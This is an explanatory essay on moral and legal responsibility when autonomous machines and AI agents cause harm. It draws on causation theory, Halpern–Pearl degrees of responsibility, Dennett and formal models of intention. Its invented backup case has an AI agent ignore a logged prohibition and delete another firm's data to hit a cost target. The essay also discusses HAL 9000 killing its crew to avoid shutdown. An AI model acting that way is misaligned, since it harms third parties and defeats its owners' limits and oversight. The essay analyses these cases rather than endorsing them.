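# When Autonomous Machines Cause Harm: Agency, Responsibility and Blame

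## What does it mean to say that a machine caused harm or is to blame?

Responsibility for the harm that machines do is a topic in moral philosophy, computer ethics and law. When a boiler bursts, people blame the firm that made it, the owner who skipped the inspection or the worker who ignored the gauge, rather than the boiler itself. Harder questions arise with autonomous machines, which select their own means, and sometimes their own goals, without step-by-step direction from a person. Driverless trains do this within narrow limits, and AI agents do it within much wider ones. AI agents are software systems, today usually built on a language model, that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

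In philosophy, "autonomous" often means able to govern oneself by one's own reasons. Engineers use the word in a weaker sense. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, treats this technical autonomy as a matter of degree, relative to human control. He writes that responsibility requires autonomy in the stronger sense, and that technical autonomy does not imply responsibility. For example, a program may run unsupervised for a month without there being any reason to hold it responsible for what it does.

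### From the toaster to HAL 9000

In his 2009 review of *Moral Machines* for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Beavers argued that a machine can be a genuine cause of harm. A toaster that bursts into flames and burns down a house causes the fire and is even, in some weak sense, responsible for it. But he considered the toaster defective rather than immoral, and said that if anyone had behaved badly, it was possibly the engineer who designed it. He contrasted the toaster with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of the crew when they plan to disconnect it. Beavers thought autonomous machines were then somewhere between a digital thermostat and HAL, and were quickly becoming more complex. He gave no date, but wrote that a day was "most certainly" coming when people would want to blame such machines for deliberately causing harm, even if philosophers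 had not settled the machines' moral status by then.

Beavers predicts that people will want to blame machines. It takes much less for this to be true than for machines to deserve blame, since people already get angry at printers. His wording allows that people may want to blame machines before they would be right to do so.

The amount of damage a machine does is a poor guide to whether it is more like the toaster or HAL. In October 2007 a semi-autonomous robotic cannon of the South African army killed nine soldiers and wounded fourteen when it "went haywire", as Wallach and Allen (2008) put it on the blog that accompanied their book. On that description, the cannon belongs with the toaster despite the deaths. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit 2006) describes a much less serious case. Colin Allen drove from Texas to California and tried to buy fuel near the Pacific coast with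 a credit card he had not used on the way, but the card was blocked. The card company's central computer had automatically flagged his account because it classed a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home, with no trail of purchases leading there, as suspicious. A human agent removed the flag after hearing his explanation by telephone.

The card computer had not malfunctioned. It did the kind of thing its makers built it to do, and it selected this action for this customer before any employee had looked at the evidence. Nobody would call it wicked, and the harm was a delay at a petrol station. But it is more like HAL than the cannon is, because it selected the action that caused the harm, while the cannon killed people because it broke down, as far as that short account shows.

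### The argument of *Moral Machines*

Wendell Wallach, of Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, and Allen, a philosopher and cognitive scientist then at Indiana University, wrote the book, which Oxford University Press published in November 2008. Their argument starts from a fact about engineering already described in the 2006 article. Hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex machine, separate teams and companies make its parts, and possibly no single person or group understands how the whole will respond to new inputs. Designers cannot specify in advance the right response to a situation they cannot foresee, so the machine needs its own way to assess the harm its options would do.

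The publisher's announcement, which Wallach and Allen posted on their blog, describes the systems of the time as "ethically blind". At best, these systems had an operational morality, in which programmers and users make all the ethical decisions. Wallach and Allen wanted engineers to start building machines with functional morality, which have some basic ethical sensitivity and regulate their actions in light of the harms they may cause and the duties they may neglect. They thought full moral agency was a long way off.

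Full moral agency is usually thought to require consciousness, understanding and free will, and the machines of 2008 had none of them. The book replied that for practical design, "functional equivalence of behavior is all that can possibly matter". Human understanding and consciousness evolved to solve specific challenges, and there may be other ways to solve them. This is a sensible answer for someone designing a safe train. It does not extend to blame without further argument, because two beings may behave alike while only one deserves resentment for it, as when a parrot and a neighbour utter the same insult but only the neighbour means it.

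In a passage that Peter Danielson quotes in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wallach and Allen write that questions of accountability after the event are important but do not offer obvious solutions to the engineering problem. The two also disagreed about whether a machine could ever be a full moral agent, but they left this disagreement out of their book. In Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, a podcast conversation with Allen, Wallach called the omission perhaps one of the book's greatest failings.

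The book also forecast that a computer system would bring about a catastrophe by "making a decision independent of human oversight". Beavers reported the timing as "within the next few years", while the authors' blog called such a disaster "just a matter of time" and likely to happen in circumstances that the designers could not predict. Later events give the forecast some support, though it is debatable whether any of them was a catastrophe or a computer's own decision. The stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 now has an entry in the AI Incident Database, *2010 Market Flash Crash*, although Princeton CITP's *The Stock-market Flash Crash* treated its cause as unsettled at the time. Wallach and Allen (2012) noted an automated program that had flooded Wall Street with millions of trades, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations' systems.

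### Four claims that ordinary speech runs together

Someone who says "the machine was responsible" may mean that it caused the harm, that it did the harm deliberately, that it deserves blame, or that the law should hold it liable. Beavers goes from the first to the third of these claims within one paragraph. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach asks in one question which faculties an agent needs before anyone may hold it "morally responsible or legally liable". Each claim needs different evidence, and one may be true when another is false.

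Saying that a machine caused harm means that it contributed causally to the outcome. This is causal responsibility, and a toaster or a storm can have it. Theories of causation differ over which contributions count, but none requires a cause to have a mind.

Saying that a machine did harm deliberately can mean that it aimed at the harm, used it as a means to something else, or foresaw and accepted it. A vandal who smashes a window aims at the damage, while a burglar breaks one to get in. A factory owner who dumps waste because it is cheap, knowing it will kill fish, is not trying to kill them, but most people would still call the killing deliberate. Deliberate harm is not always wrong. A passer-by who deliberately breaks a car window to free a baby on a hot day deserves thanks.

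To blame someone is to judge, resent, protest against or rebuke them for a wrong. A person is blameworthy if they deserve blame, whether or not they receive it. An embezzler who is never caught is still blameworthy, while a scapegoat is blamed without deserving it. A person can also be blameworthy for harm they didn't intend, as when a driver reads a message at the wheel and hits a cyclist.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or to undergo punishment for it. It often follows fault but can exist without it. In many legal systems, the keeper of a dangerous animal must pay for the harm it causes even if the keeper took every precaution, and having to pay does not imply a judgment about the keeper's character.

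### Control and knowledge

Someone is morally responsible for an action when praise or blame for it could be fitting, and philosophers usually give two conditions for this. Both go back to Aristotle, who held that force and ignorance make an act involuntary. The control condition requires that the action was the agent's own doing, rather than the result of a shove or a seizure, and on many accounts that she could have held back. The knowledge condition requires that she knew what she was doing and roughly what would result. Some philosophers add that she must have known it was wrong.

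Ignorance excuses an agent only when it is not the agent's fault. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle has an excuse, but a nurse who did not read the label has a much weaker one or none.

Müller's remark that responsibility requires autonomy is close to the control condition. In the 2006 article, Allen and colleagues apply the knowledge condition to machines. They grant that an autonomous system which "ignorantly causes harm" may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, but add that this sort of blamelessness gives too little protection to the people a complex machine might hurt. Their remedy is a machine that is aware of possible harmful consequences and selects its actions accordingly. They do not discuss a side effect of this remedy, which is that an engineer who makes a machine register the harm it is about to do, for good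 reasons of safety, also removes ignorance as an excuse for that harm.

A machine might satisfy the conditions of control and knowledge in some limited sense and still not be a candidate for blame. The two conditions apply to the actions of beings that people already count as moral agents, meaning beings whose actions others can judge right or wrong as their own. A three-year-old who pulls a cat's tail controls her hand and may know that the cat hates it, but sensible adults hold back most of the blame they would direct at a grown man. (The cat is a moral patient, meaning that the child can wrong it, although it is not a moral agent.)

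### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, proposed a classification of machines that bears on this question. He introduced it in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006) and restated it for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intends them. Moor's example is the robotic camel jockey in Qatar, which reduces the exploitation of children as riders. Even a digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time.

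An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, typically safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine, for example, must hand out the right amount of money, and its developers have programmed it to check the account and limit the daily withdrawal.

An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. In 2009 Moor found these agents only in fiction, such as Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. He also imagined a robot that distributes aid after a hurricane and must determine whom to help first.

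A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements, can often justify them, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about something). The standard example is a normal adult human.

Moor also described unethical versions of some of his kinds of agent. One is a program with the millennium bug, which stores years as two digits and so treats dates from 2000 on as earlier than those of the late twentieth century. The program does good until the end of 1999 and harm afterwards, though its code does not change. Another is the spam zombie, a computer that a virus has set up to send junk email. Moor describes it as having a built-in vice.

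Moor discusses responsibility only briefly. He says that robots that fall short of full ethical agency would have no rights, and that people could hold them "causally responsible" and then repair or reprogram them. In effect, he accepts that these robots can cause harm but not that they are to blame for it, and he proposes repair instead of punishment. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects that Moor's weaker agents are not agents at all. If so, agency does not increase by degrees from the robot camel jockey to the adult human, and a machine does not strictly perform "actions" until it reaches the top category. Moor's classification is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulation in light of the European Union's AI Act.

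### The backup case

An invented example helps distinguish the four claims. A company tells its AI agent to cut data storage costs. The agent has access to a storage system that another firm also uses, and it deletes that firm's backups. This lowers the company's bill, but the other firm loses its files.

In version A, the fault version, a coding error makes the agent pick the wrong folder. In version B, the mistake version, the agent misreads a permission and treats the other firm's files as ones it may delete. In version C, the knowing violation, the agent's own work log contains a note that the owner forbids deletion, but the agent deletes the files anyway to meet its savings target.

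In every version the agent was a cause of the loss, at least in the sense in which the toaster was a cause of the fire. The question of liability may not vary much either, since the other firm has lost the same files each time and will want compensation. It could seek this from the developer that built the agent, the deployer that put it into service, or the user who gave it the task (here the deployer and the user are the same company). But the claims about deliberateness and blame look different from version to version.

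Version A is the same kind of case as the toaster or Moor's program with the millennium bug, and any fault lies with people. In version B, a human clerk in the agent's place would plead ignorance, and her employer would ask whether she had read the permission with reasonable care. It is much less clear what reasonable care would be for a software agent, or whether we should instead ask why the company gave it the power to delete.

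In version C, the same clerk would clearly deserve blame. She read the prohibition, nobody forced her, and she deliberately deleted the files as a means to her target, even if she wished the other firm no ill. The agent in version C goes through the same outward steps. It looks like the counterpart that Moor did not describe, an explicit agent that processes the relevant rule and acts against it. But a note in a record is not obviously knowledge, and this note, read strictly, covers only the prohibition, not the damage that would follow from ignoring it. It is just as unclear whether selecting the deletion amounts to the kind of control that blame requires.

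Versions B and C leave the same empty folder behind, so we can tell them apart only by checking the record. Danielson, in his review of *Moral Machines*, observed that aircraft and a growing number of trucks carried data recorders, but few private cars did, and he attributed the difference to ownership. A fleet operator has a reason to want the evidence because its interests may differ from its drivers', while someone who drives his own car has little reason to install a device that could provide evidence against him. The company with the storage bill is in a similar position to the private driver, because it owns the agent, set the target, and may well decide how much of the agent's work to log.

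## When is a machine the cause of a harm, and not only a link in the chain?

In the backup case, the agent sent the command that emptied the other firm's folder, but the command would have failed if the company had not given the agent access to the storage system. The company can truthfully say that the agent deleted the files, and the other firm can truthfully reply that the company let the agent in. Anyone who wants to know what caused the loss needs a way to work out what the agent and the company each contributed.

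### The but-for test

Courts in the English-speaking world usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without a particular act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this "but-for" test as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in criminal law and in tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

The files would have survived if the agent had never sent the command. They would also have survived if the company had never granted the agent access, because the storage system would have rejected the command. The command and the grant of access are both but-for causes, so saying that the agent caused the loss does not deny that the company caused it too. When several wrongful acts were each necessary for a harm, Anglo-American courts commonly hold every wrongdoer liable for all of it.

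The test counts too many things as causes. The same encyclopedia entry points out that Henry VIII's obesity was probably necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada, but nobody would call it a cause. The test would also make the other firm's choice of storage a cause of its loss, since the firm would still have its files if it had rented storage elsewhere.

The but-for test can also be hard to apply, because someone has to establish what would have happened without the defendant's act. If a defendant destroys a life preserver on a tugboat and a crewman later falls overboard and drowns, a court must ask whether anyone would have thrown the life preserver in time, and often nobody knows.

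The best-known problem with the but-for test is that it misses some causes. Two people independently start fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire would have been enough, so neither was necessary, and by the test neither caused the damage. Judges have found this absurd. In a variant, one fire destroys the house before the other reaches it. Almost everyone says the fire that arrived first was the cause, but it also fails the test, because the other fire would have burned the house anyway.

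Some legal theorists have proposed solving this problem with the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it was a "necessary element of a sufficient set" of conditions. Either of the merged fires, together with dry timber and oxygen, was enough to burn the house, but the timber and oxygen alone were not. Under the test, then, both fires were causes.

### Changing one thing while holding others fixed

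The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl made the idea of a cause precise enough to calculate with. Their paper *Causes and Explanations* proposes a definition of actual causes, meaning the events that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion.

Their method begins with a model made of variables and equations. For the backup case we need three variables. D is 1 if the agent sends the deletion command and 0 if it does not. G is 1 if the company has granted access, and L is 1 if the files are lost. One equation connects them:

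L = D × G

Everything else is background, including that the storage system was running and that the other firm had no second copy. The equation works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. If a flood destroys the files, L becomes 1, but this does not make the agent send a command.

To test whether the command was a cause, we intervene on the model by setting D to 0, overriding whatever normally determines it, and leaving G at 1. L is then 0 × 1 = 0, so the loss depended on the command. If we instead set G to 0 and leave D at 1, L is again 0, so the loss also depended on the grant.

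So far this is the but-for test in algebra. The gain comes in cases with a backup cause, where Halpern and Pearl also allow tests in circumstances that did not occur. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out the definition as three conditions:

1. The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some way of fixing other variables so that the outcome depends on the candidate. If we change the candidate, the outcome disappears. If we restore it, the outcome returns, and it still returns when we set any of the steps between them back to what they actually were.
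3. The candidate contains nothing superfluous. If Suzy throws a rock and sneezes, and the rock breaks a bottle, the throw is a cause of the breakage but "the throw and the sneeze" is not.

The last part of the second condition deals with the fire that arrived too late. Suppose two agents send deletion commands a second apart. The earlier command erases the files, and the later one finds an empty folder. We add a variable for whether each command erased anything. To test the earlier command, we hold fixed the fact that the later one erased nothing, then cancel the earlier one. The files survive, so the earlier command was a cause. To test the later command, we have to suppose that the earlier one was never sent. The later command could then lead to the loss only by erasing the files itself. But it actually erased nothing, and when we hold that fact fixed, the files survive, so the later command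 was not a cause.

A modeller who left out the variables for what each command erased would instead count both commands as causes. Halpern and Pearl accept this. They hold that people who disagree about a cause should argue about which model represents the situation better, and they note that legal arguments often take this form already. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), a later paper that builds on theirs, concedes that the choice of model makes judgments of actual causation partly subjective, though not causation itself.

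This matters for machines because somebody chooses the variables. If the company's expert treats the grant of access as part of the background, like the electricity supply, the agent's command is the only candidate left. The other firm should insist on putting G back into the model. The definition is also disputed. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls the Halpern and Pearl definitions by far the most influential accounts, but also counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them, and Halpern and Pearl have revised them several times.

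### Three agents and one deletion

Now suppose the company runs three copies of its agent. The storage system collects deletion requests during the day, and at midnight it empties each folder for which at least one agent has made a request. All three agents request the deletion of the other firm's backups.

None of the three requests is a but-for cause, since the other two would have been enough. The grant of access still is. Under the Halpern and Pearl definition every request is a cause, but it seems wrong to treat each one exactly like the single command in the original case. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of responsibility:

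degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables we would have to change from their actual values to make the outcome depend on the candidate cause. If we withdraw only the second agent's request, the third agent's request still empties the folder, whatever the first agent does. If we withdraw both, the folder is emptied only if the first agent requests it. So k is 2 for the first agent, and its degree of responsibility is 1/3. The same calculation gives 1/3 for each of the others. A but-for cause needs no such changes, so its k is 0 and its degree is 1. Something that is not a cause has degree 0.

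Here k is the number of other participants who would have to act differently before one participant's action mattered, not the total number of other participants. Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6 rather than 1/11. If the result is 6–5, each of the six people who voted for the winner has degree 1.

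The storage system's rule makes a similar difference. The table assumes that all three agents send a request.

| Requests needed to empty the folder | k for each agent | Degree for each agent | Degree for the grant of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Any two | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last rule is the safest, because one faulty agent cannot delete anything alone. But when all three agents request the deletion, it gives each of them the highest degree. Under the "any one" rule, a deployer can lower each machine's degree by adding more machines, but this does not lower its own. If the company ran a hundred agents under that rule and all of them asked for the deletion, each agent's degree would fall to 1/100, while that of the company's grant would stay at 1.

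The degrees in the first row add up to 2, so they can't be shares of a bill. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, make the same point about their audit system, which applies the formula to groups of AI agents and robots. Every command in the system carries its sender's signature and cites the earlier messages that prompted it. After an accident, the system discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, grades the rest, and re-runs the incident without each alleged cause. Software incidents can sometimes be re-run, unlike the drowning from the tugboat, but Du and Chen get exact replays only when they control the models and settings completely. When a model runs on a provider's servers, they get a statistical estimate.

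They also mark some agents as conduits, which faithfully pass on what another agent or person sent them. A conduit is, in one clear sense, only a link in the chain. In the backup case, the agent would have been a conduit if a manager had typed the name of the folder and the agent had forwarded the request, even though its message would still have been a but-for cause. In fact, the company asked for lower costs and the agent picked the folder, so the agent originated the command. But a machine needs very little ability to originate something in this sense. The card company's computer, for example, originated the block on Colin Allen's credit card.

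Chockler and Halpern's formula measures a kind of causal responsibility. They deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives open to it, and they say that answering moral questions requires considering both.

They also define a "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility that the agent should have expected to have, given the probabilities it assigned before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The man with the live rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

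For the single agent, this number differs between two versions of the backup case. In version B, the mistake, suppose the agent's software assigned a probability of 1/20 that the folder belonged to someone else. Its degree of blame for the other firm's loss is then 1/20. In version C, the knowing violation, the log lists an owner who forbids deletion, so the probability and the degree of blame should both be close to 1. But this calculation works only if the agent has beliefs to which we can attach probabilities. A spreadsheet could produce the same figures, so they don't settle the original question of whether a figure in a program amounts to knowledge.

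### Acts that break the chain

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the English legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré used ordinary speech to study which of a harm's countless necessary conditions people pick out as its causes. They found that people pick out free, deliberate and informed human acts, and abnormal events or coincidences. When one of these comes between an earlier act and the harm, it breaks the chain of causation, and the earlier act is treated as a background condition.

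In one example, a prisoner's friend sets a bomb against a prison wall, knowing that the blast will kill a guard. The fuse goes out. A passing stranger relights it because he would enjoy an explosion, and the guard dies. The friend's act was a but-for cause of the death, but under the standard legal doctrine he did not legally cause it, because the stranger did. The friend would also not be the legal cause if lightning relit the fuse.

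Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in experimental psychology for both of Hart and Honoré's principles, which is evidence that they described ordinary thinking correctly. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) also considers a version of the formal definition that accounts for what is normal, because what is normal affects what people call a cause.

If a machine's choice could break the chain as the stranger's did, the agent in version C would be the cause of the loss, and what the company and the developer did would only be background conditions.

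The argument that a machine can be the cause of a harm starts from its autonomy. *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* describes as conventional the argument that developers and operators cannot easily answer for what an AI system does, because the system acts autonomously. Huberman argues that when machines learn, it may be impossible to trace the harm they do to a wrongful act by a designer, manufacturer or user. A defender of the machine's independence could add that courts cannot look inside a human mind either. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that legal intent has never simply described inner mental states, and that courts routinely infer or impute it. If they are right, a court might find that an AI agent acted deliberately without first deciding whether it has a mind.

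The difficulty is that an intervening person must meet many conditions under the doctrine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she must act after the defendant, make a significant causal contribution, and do so independently of any motive the defendant supplied. She must be highly culpable, which usually means that she intends the harm. She must act voluntarily and without coercion. She must also be a responsible agent, so she cannot be very young, insane or very drunk.

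The agent in version C meets the conditions about timing and causal contribution. It does not meet the one about motive with respect to the company, because it deleted the files to reach a savings target that the company had set. The developer might have a better argument, because it set no such target. But the remaining conditions require the agent to be culpable and responsible, and nobody has yet shown that it is either. A company that says "the machine broke the chain, so the machine is responsible and we are not" is assuming what it has to prove. *Attributing Legal Consequences to and from AI Systems* finds a similar assumption in talk about self-driving cars, where asking who is liable when "the AI is driving" already attributes the driving to the AI rather than to its developers or users.

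Unpredictability is not enough to make a machine the cause of a harm. An earlier version of the encyclopedia entry, also called *Causation in the Law*, explains that a man who kills with a spring-gun, a firearm that goes off when someone trips a wire, has killed directly. This holds even if the mechanism leaves something to chance, like a revolver with one bullet in six chambers, or if the "mechanism" is a human being whom he has hypnotised or deceived. The comparison fits best when the person who sets up the machine wants the harm, whereas the company wanted only a smaller bill. Still, if chance in a mechanism broke the causal chain, the man with the revolver would also have an excuse.

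Even human choices don't always break the chain of causation. The same entry discusses a British case in which young offenders vandalised yachts. The government department in charge of them could not use the boys' choice as a defence, because the vandalism was rather predictable. A company that gives an agent a target and broad powers is in a similar position if it could have predicted that the agent would overstep.

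An abnormal event, such as a lightning strike, can also break the chain of causation, and an agent's behaviour might count as one if it were freakish enough. The machine would not need a mind for this, but it would not be blameworthy either, just as lightning is not. Such abnormality would be hard to establish in the backup case, because coding errors and misread permissions are familiar sorts of accident. In version C, the company told the agent to find its own way of saving money, so the company has little ground for calling the agent's method freakish.

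Finally, *Legal Causation and AI* (2024) warns that if an AI can count as an intervening agent, people could avoid liability by using one. Lawmakers have reason to take this seriously, and California has already barred the defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". But this argument from consequences concerns what courts ought to do, and does not show that a machine's choice could never be free, deliberate and informed. For now, the case against treating machines as intervening agents is stronger, because anyone who thinks a machine can break the causal chain would first have to show that it is a responsible agent, and autonomy in the engineer's sense does not show this.

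A later event can also break the chain between a machine's action and a harm. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (2017), a note in the *Texas Law Review*, describes a hypothetical hospital program that wrongly recommends surgery. The anaesthetist then gives an incorrect dose and kills the patient. The program's recommendation is a but-for cause of the death, because there would have been no operation without it, yet many people would name the anaesthetist as the cause. In the backup case, no person acted between the agent's command and the empty folder.

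### Events and agents

Beavers's phrase "genuine cause" can mean something stronger than any of these tests cover. The tests all concern event causation, in which one event brings about another. When we say the toaster caused the fire, we mean that an event in the toaster, perhaps a short circuit, led to the fire.

Some philosophers, among them Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century and Roderick Chisholm in the twentieth, held that people cause things in another way, called agent causation. On their view, when a woman raises her arm, she herself causes it to rise, and no event inside her is the full cause. They argued that free action requires this, because if her decision is only the effect of earlier events, the chain of causes passes through her instead of starting with her.

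Anyone who accepts agent causation for people but denies it to machines has to explain what people have that machines lack. A software agent seems a poor candidate for agent causation because its output follows from its program, its instructions, the data it has received and sometimes a random number, all of which affect it through ordinary events. But a neuroscientist could describe a human decision in much the same way.

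Many philosophers reject agent causation. They object that a person exists both before and during her action, so her existence alone cannot explain why the action happened when it did. In their view, a person causes something when her beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Whether a machine can be more than a link in the chain would then depend on whether it has states of this sort, and we cannot find that out by tracing the chain further back.

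Legal usage doesn't settle the question. Lawyers speak of damage by the "agency" of animals, motor vehicles and fire, according to an older entry on legal causation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Courts look for the connection between an action and its outcome, and mostly don't consider how the agent is connected to her action.

In all three versions of the backup case, the single agent's command has a degree of responsibility of 1. The versions differ only in what led to the command: a coding error in version A, a misread permission in version B and the savings target in version C. The note in version C makes the agent's conduct look worst, but it did not cause the loss, because the agent would have deleted the files without it. The agent had the prohibition in its record and acted as if it weren't there. A human clerk would deserve blame for that, but a causal test counts only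 what made a difference, and by that test the toaster's short circuit also has a degree of 1 for the fire.

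## Can a machine do harm deliberately?

Most people would call the deletion in the backup case deliberate only in version C, where the agent went ahead despite the prohibition in its log. Calling a harm deliberate is a claim about the agent's reasons. But even if a software agent can have reasons, harming the owner was probably not one of them.

### Ends, means and side effects

Breaking a window was the vandal's end and the burglar's means of getting in, while the dead fish were a side effect that the factory owner foresaw and accepted. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask who would be disappointed if the harm did not happen. The vandal and the burglar would both have failed if the glass had held, but the factory owner would have lost nothing if the fish had survived.

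Moral philosophers disagree about how much it matters whether a harm is intended. A traditional rule, the doctrine of double effect, permits an action with a bad effect only if the agent doesn't intend that effect, either as an end or as a means, and the good effects outweigh it. The usual illustration is a runaway trolley heading for five people. A bystander can pull a lever that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one man, and most people think he may. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main one, so the bystander needs the trolley to hit the man and stop before it reaches the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) note in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* that people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in this variant.

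Lawyers draw a similar line between direct intent, where someone wants a result, and indirect intent, where they are almost certain it will follow from something else they want. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from the legal scholar Hal Ashton, in which a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on the plane. He does not need the passengers to die, but he intends their deaths indirectly, which is enough for murder.

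In version C, the company gave the agent the goal of lowering the bill, and emptying the folder was the means. The owner's loss did not itself lower the bill. If the owner had kept a second copy elsewhere, the company would have saved just as much without causing any loss. So the agent did not aim at the loss, but at most accepted it. Breaking the prohibition saved no money either, so it was also a side effect.

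Even accepting a harm requires foreseeing it, and the note in the log mentions only the prohibition. If the log also recorded that these were the owner's only copies, the agent would resemble the factory owner. Without such a record, it is more like a trespasser who ignores a sign and never asks what the sign protects.

### Dennett on HAL and Deep Blue

All this assumes that a machine can have goals and foresee results. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, thought that some computers of the 1990s already could, in a modest sense. In *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), he asked whether HAL 9000 was guilty of murder. The MIT Press republished the essay in 2020 as *Did HAL Commit Murder?*

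Dennett begins with a 1981 newspaper report about a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, where a malfunctioning robot arm killed a repairman by pushing him against a milling machine, which crushed him. Machines kill workers every day, and Dennett thinks this death made the news in Philadelphia because people imagined that a robot might have a mind and evil intentions. Murder requires mens rea, a "guilty mind". The definition Dennett quotes covers states of purpose, states of belief, and negligence. None of these requires emotion, so a killer who feels nothing is no less guilty.

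Daniel Dennett calls something an intentional system if we can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing to it beliefs, desires and enough rationality to act on them. He calls this way of predicting behaviour the "intentional stance". His example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue calculated that it had time to capture a stray pawn, a move the grandmasters watching would not have dared to make. Dennett credits Deep Blue with the winning moves because its designers did not find them.

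Nobody could have predicted Deep Blue's moves by tracing its circuits, but a strong player could make a fair guess by asking what it was trying to achieve and what it had noticed. A critic may think that this account attributes purposes too easily, since we can also say that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer. But we can predict a thermostat from its wiring alone, without attributing a purpose to it.

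Dennett does not think such "skeletal" beliefs and desires are enough for guilt. Deep Blue could only play chess and could not even cheat, so it had no opportunity to do wrong. To act in the wider world, it would have to manage many projects at once, which would require noticing its own bad habits, oversights and dead ends. It would need beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires, which Dennett calls higher-order intentionality and considers a precondition for moral responsibility. Without it, a machine follows its policies but cannot examine or criticise them, and nobody can persuade it to adopt better ones. Deep Blue avoided searching the same line of play twice only because its designers had built that habit in.

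HAL seems to have higher-order states. He tells the crew that he can't rid himself of a suspicion about the mission, and this remark expresses a belief about his own thinking. He also assures the astronaut Dave that he is enthusiastic about the mission, perhaps insincerely. Dennett observes that a being able to mean such a statement must also be able to say it without meaning it.

Dennett holds that responsibility requires higher-order thought, but he readily ascribes purposes to Deep Blue, which lacks it. On his view, then, a machine can do something on purpose without being responsible for it. A deliberate killing may also be blameless. If Dennett had to defend HAL in court, he would plead duress, since the crew planned to disconnect HAL, who might not have known that this could be reversed. This defence assumes that HAL acted for a reason.

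The agent in version C fairly easily qualifies as an intentional system, because we can explain the deletion by the agent's target and the information it had about the folder. A higher-order state would be something like doubting whether it had understood the prohibition, or recognizing that it was putting the target ahead of a rule.

### Testing for intention

We can attribute goals to a machine by taking the intentional stance, but this does not establish which effects of an action the machine intended. Two groups of researchers have proposed definitions of intention that are precise enough to calculate with, both using the causal models from the theory of actual causes.

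Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add to a causal model a set of probabilities, which represent the agent's beliefs, and a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number according to how much the agent prefers it. They assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. An agent intends an action if it has at least one alternative and expects none of the alternatives to turn out better. Someone having an epileptic seizure has no alternative, so she does not intend her movements.

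The basic idea for outcomes is that an agent intends a result if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that result. In their example, Louis plants a bomb under a restaurant table to kill Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. Sibella will be at the table too. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it could not affect Rufus, but he would have planted it even if it could not affect Sibella, so he intends to kill only Rufus.

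This simple version fails if Louis wants both of them dead and either death would be reason enough. Take away the bomb's effect on Rufus, and Louis still plants it for Sibella. Take away its effect on Sibella, and he still plants it for Rufus. The simple test then has him intending neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look at sets of outcomes. Let *a* be the action and *a′* an alternative. The agent intends to affect the outcomes in a set if

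expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of *a′* with those outcomes fixed as *a* would have left them

and no smaller part of the set is enough to make this true. In other words, once the agent has these results for free, it has no further motive for *a*. To say which particular result the agent intended, they add that it must be the best one the agent thought possible. A surgeon whose patient dies on the table intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

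Ward and colleagues found a fault in that last step. Suppose an algorithm recommends videos and is rewarded when the user watches them. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm an even higher reward, although it can't make this happen. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when he is asleep, because that is the best possible result. Ward and colleagues instead consider the result in the particular circumstances. An agent intended to cause a result with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had it also been guaranteed to cause that result. They still require that the set of results contain nothing superfluous.

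They illustrate this with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would not light the fire if the money were going to arrive anyway. But he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

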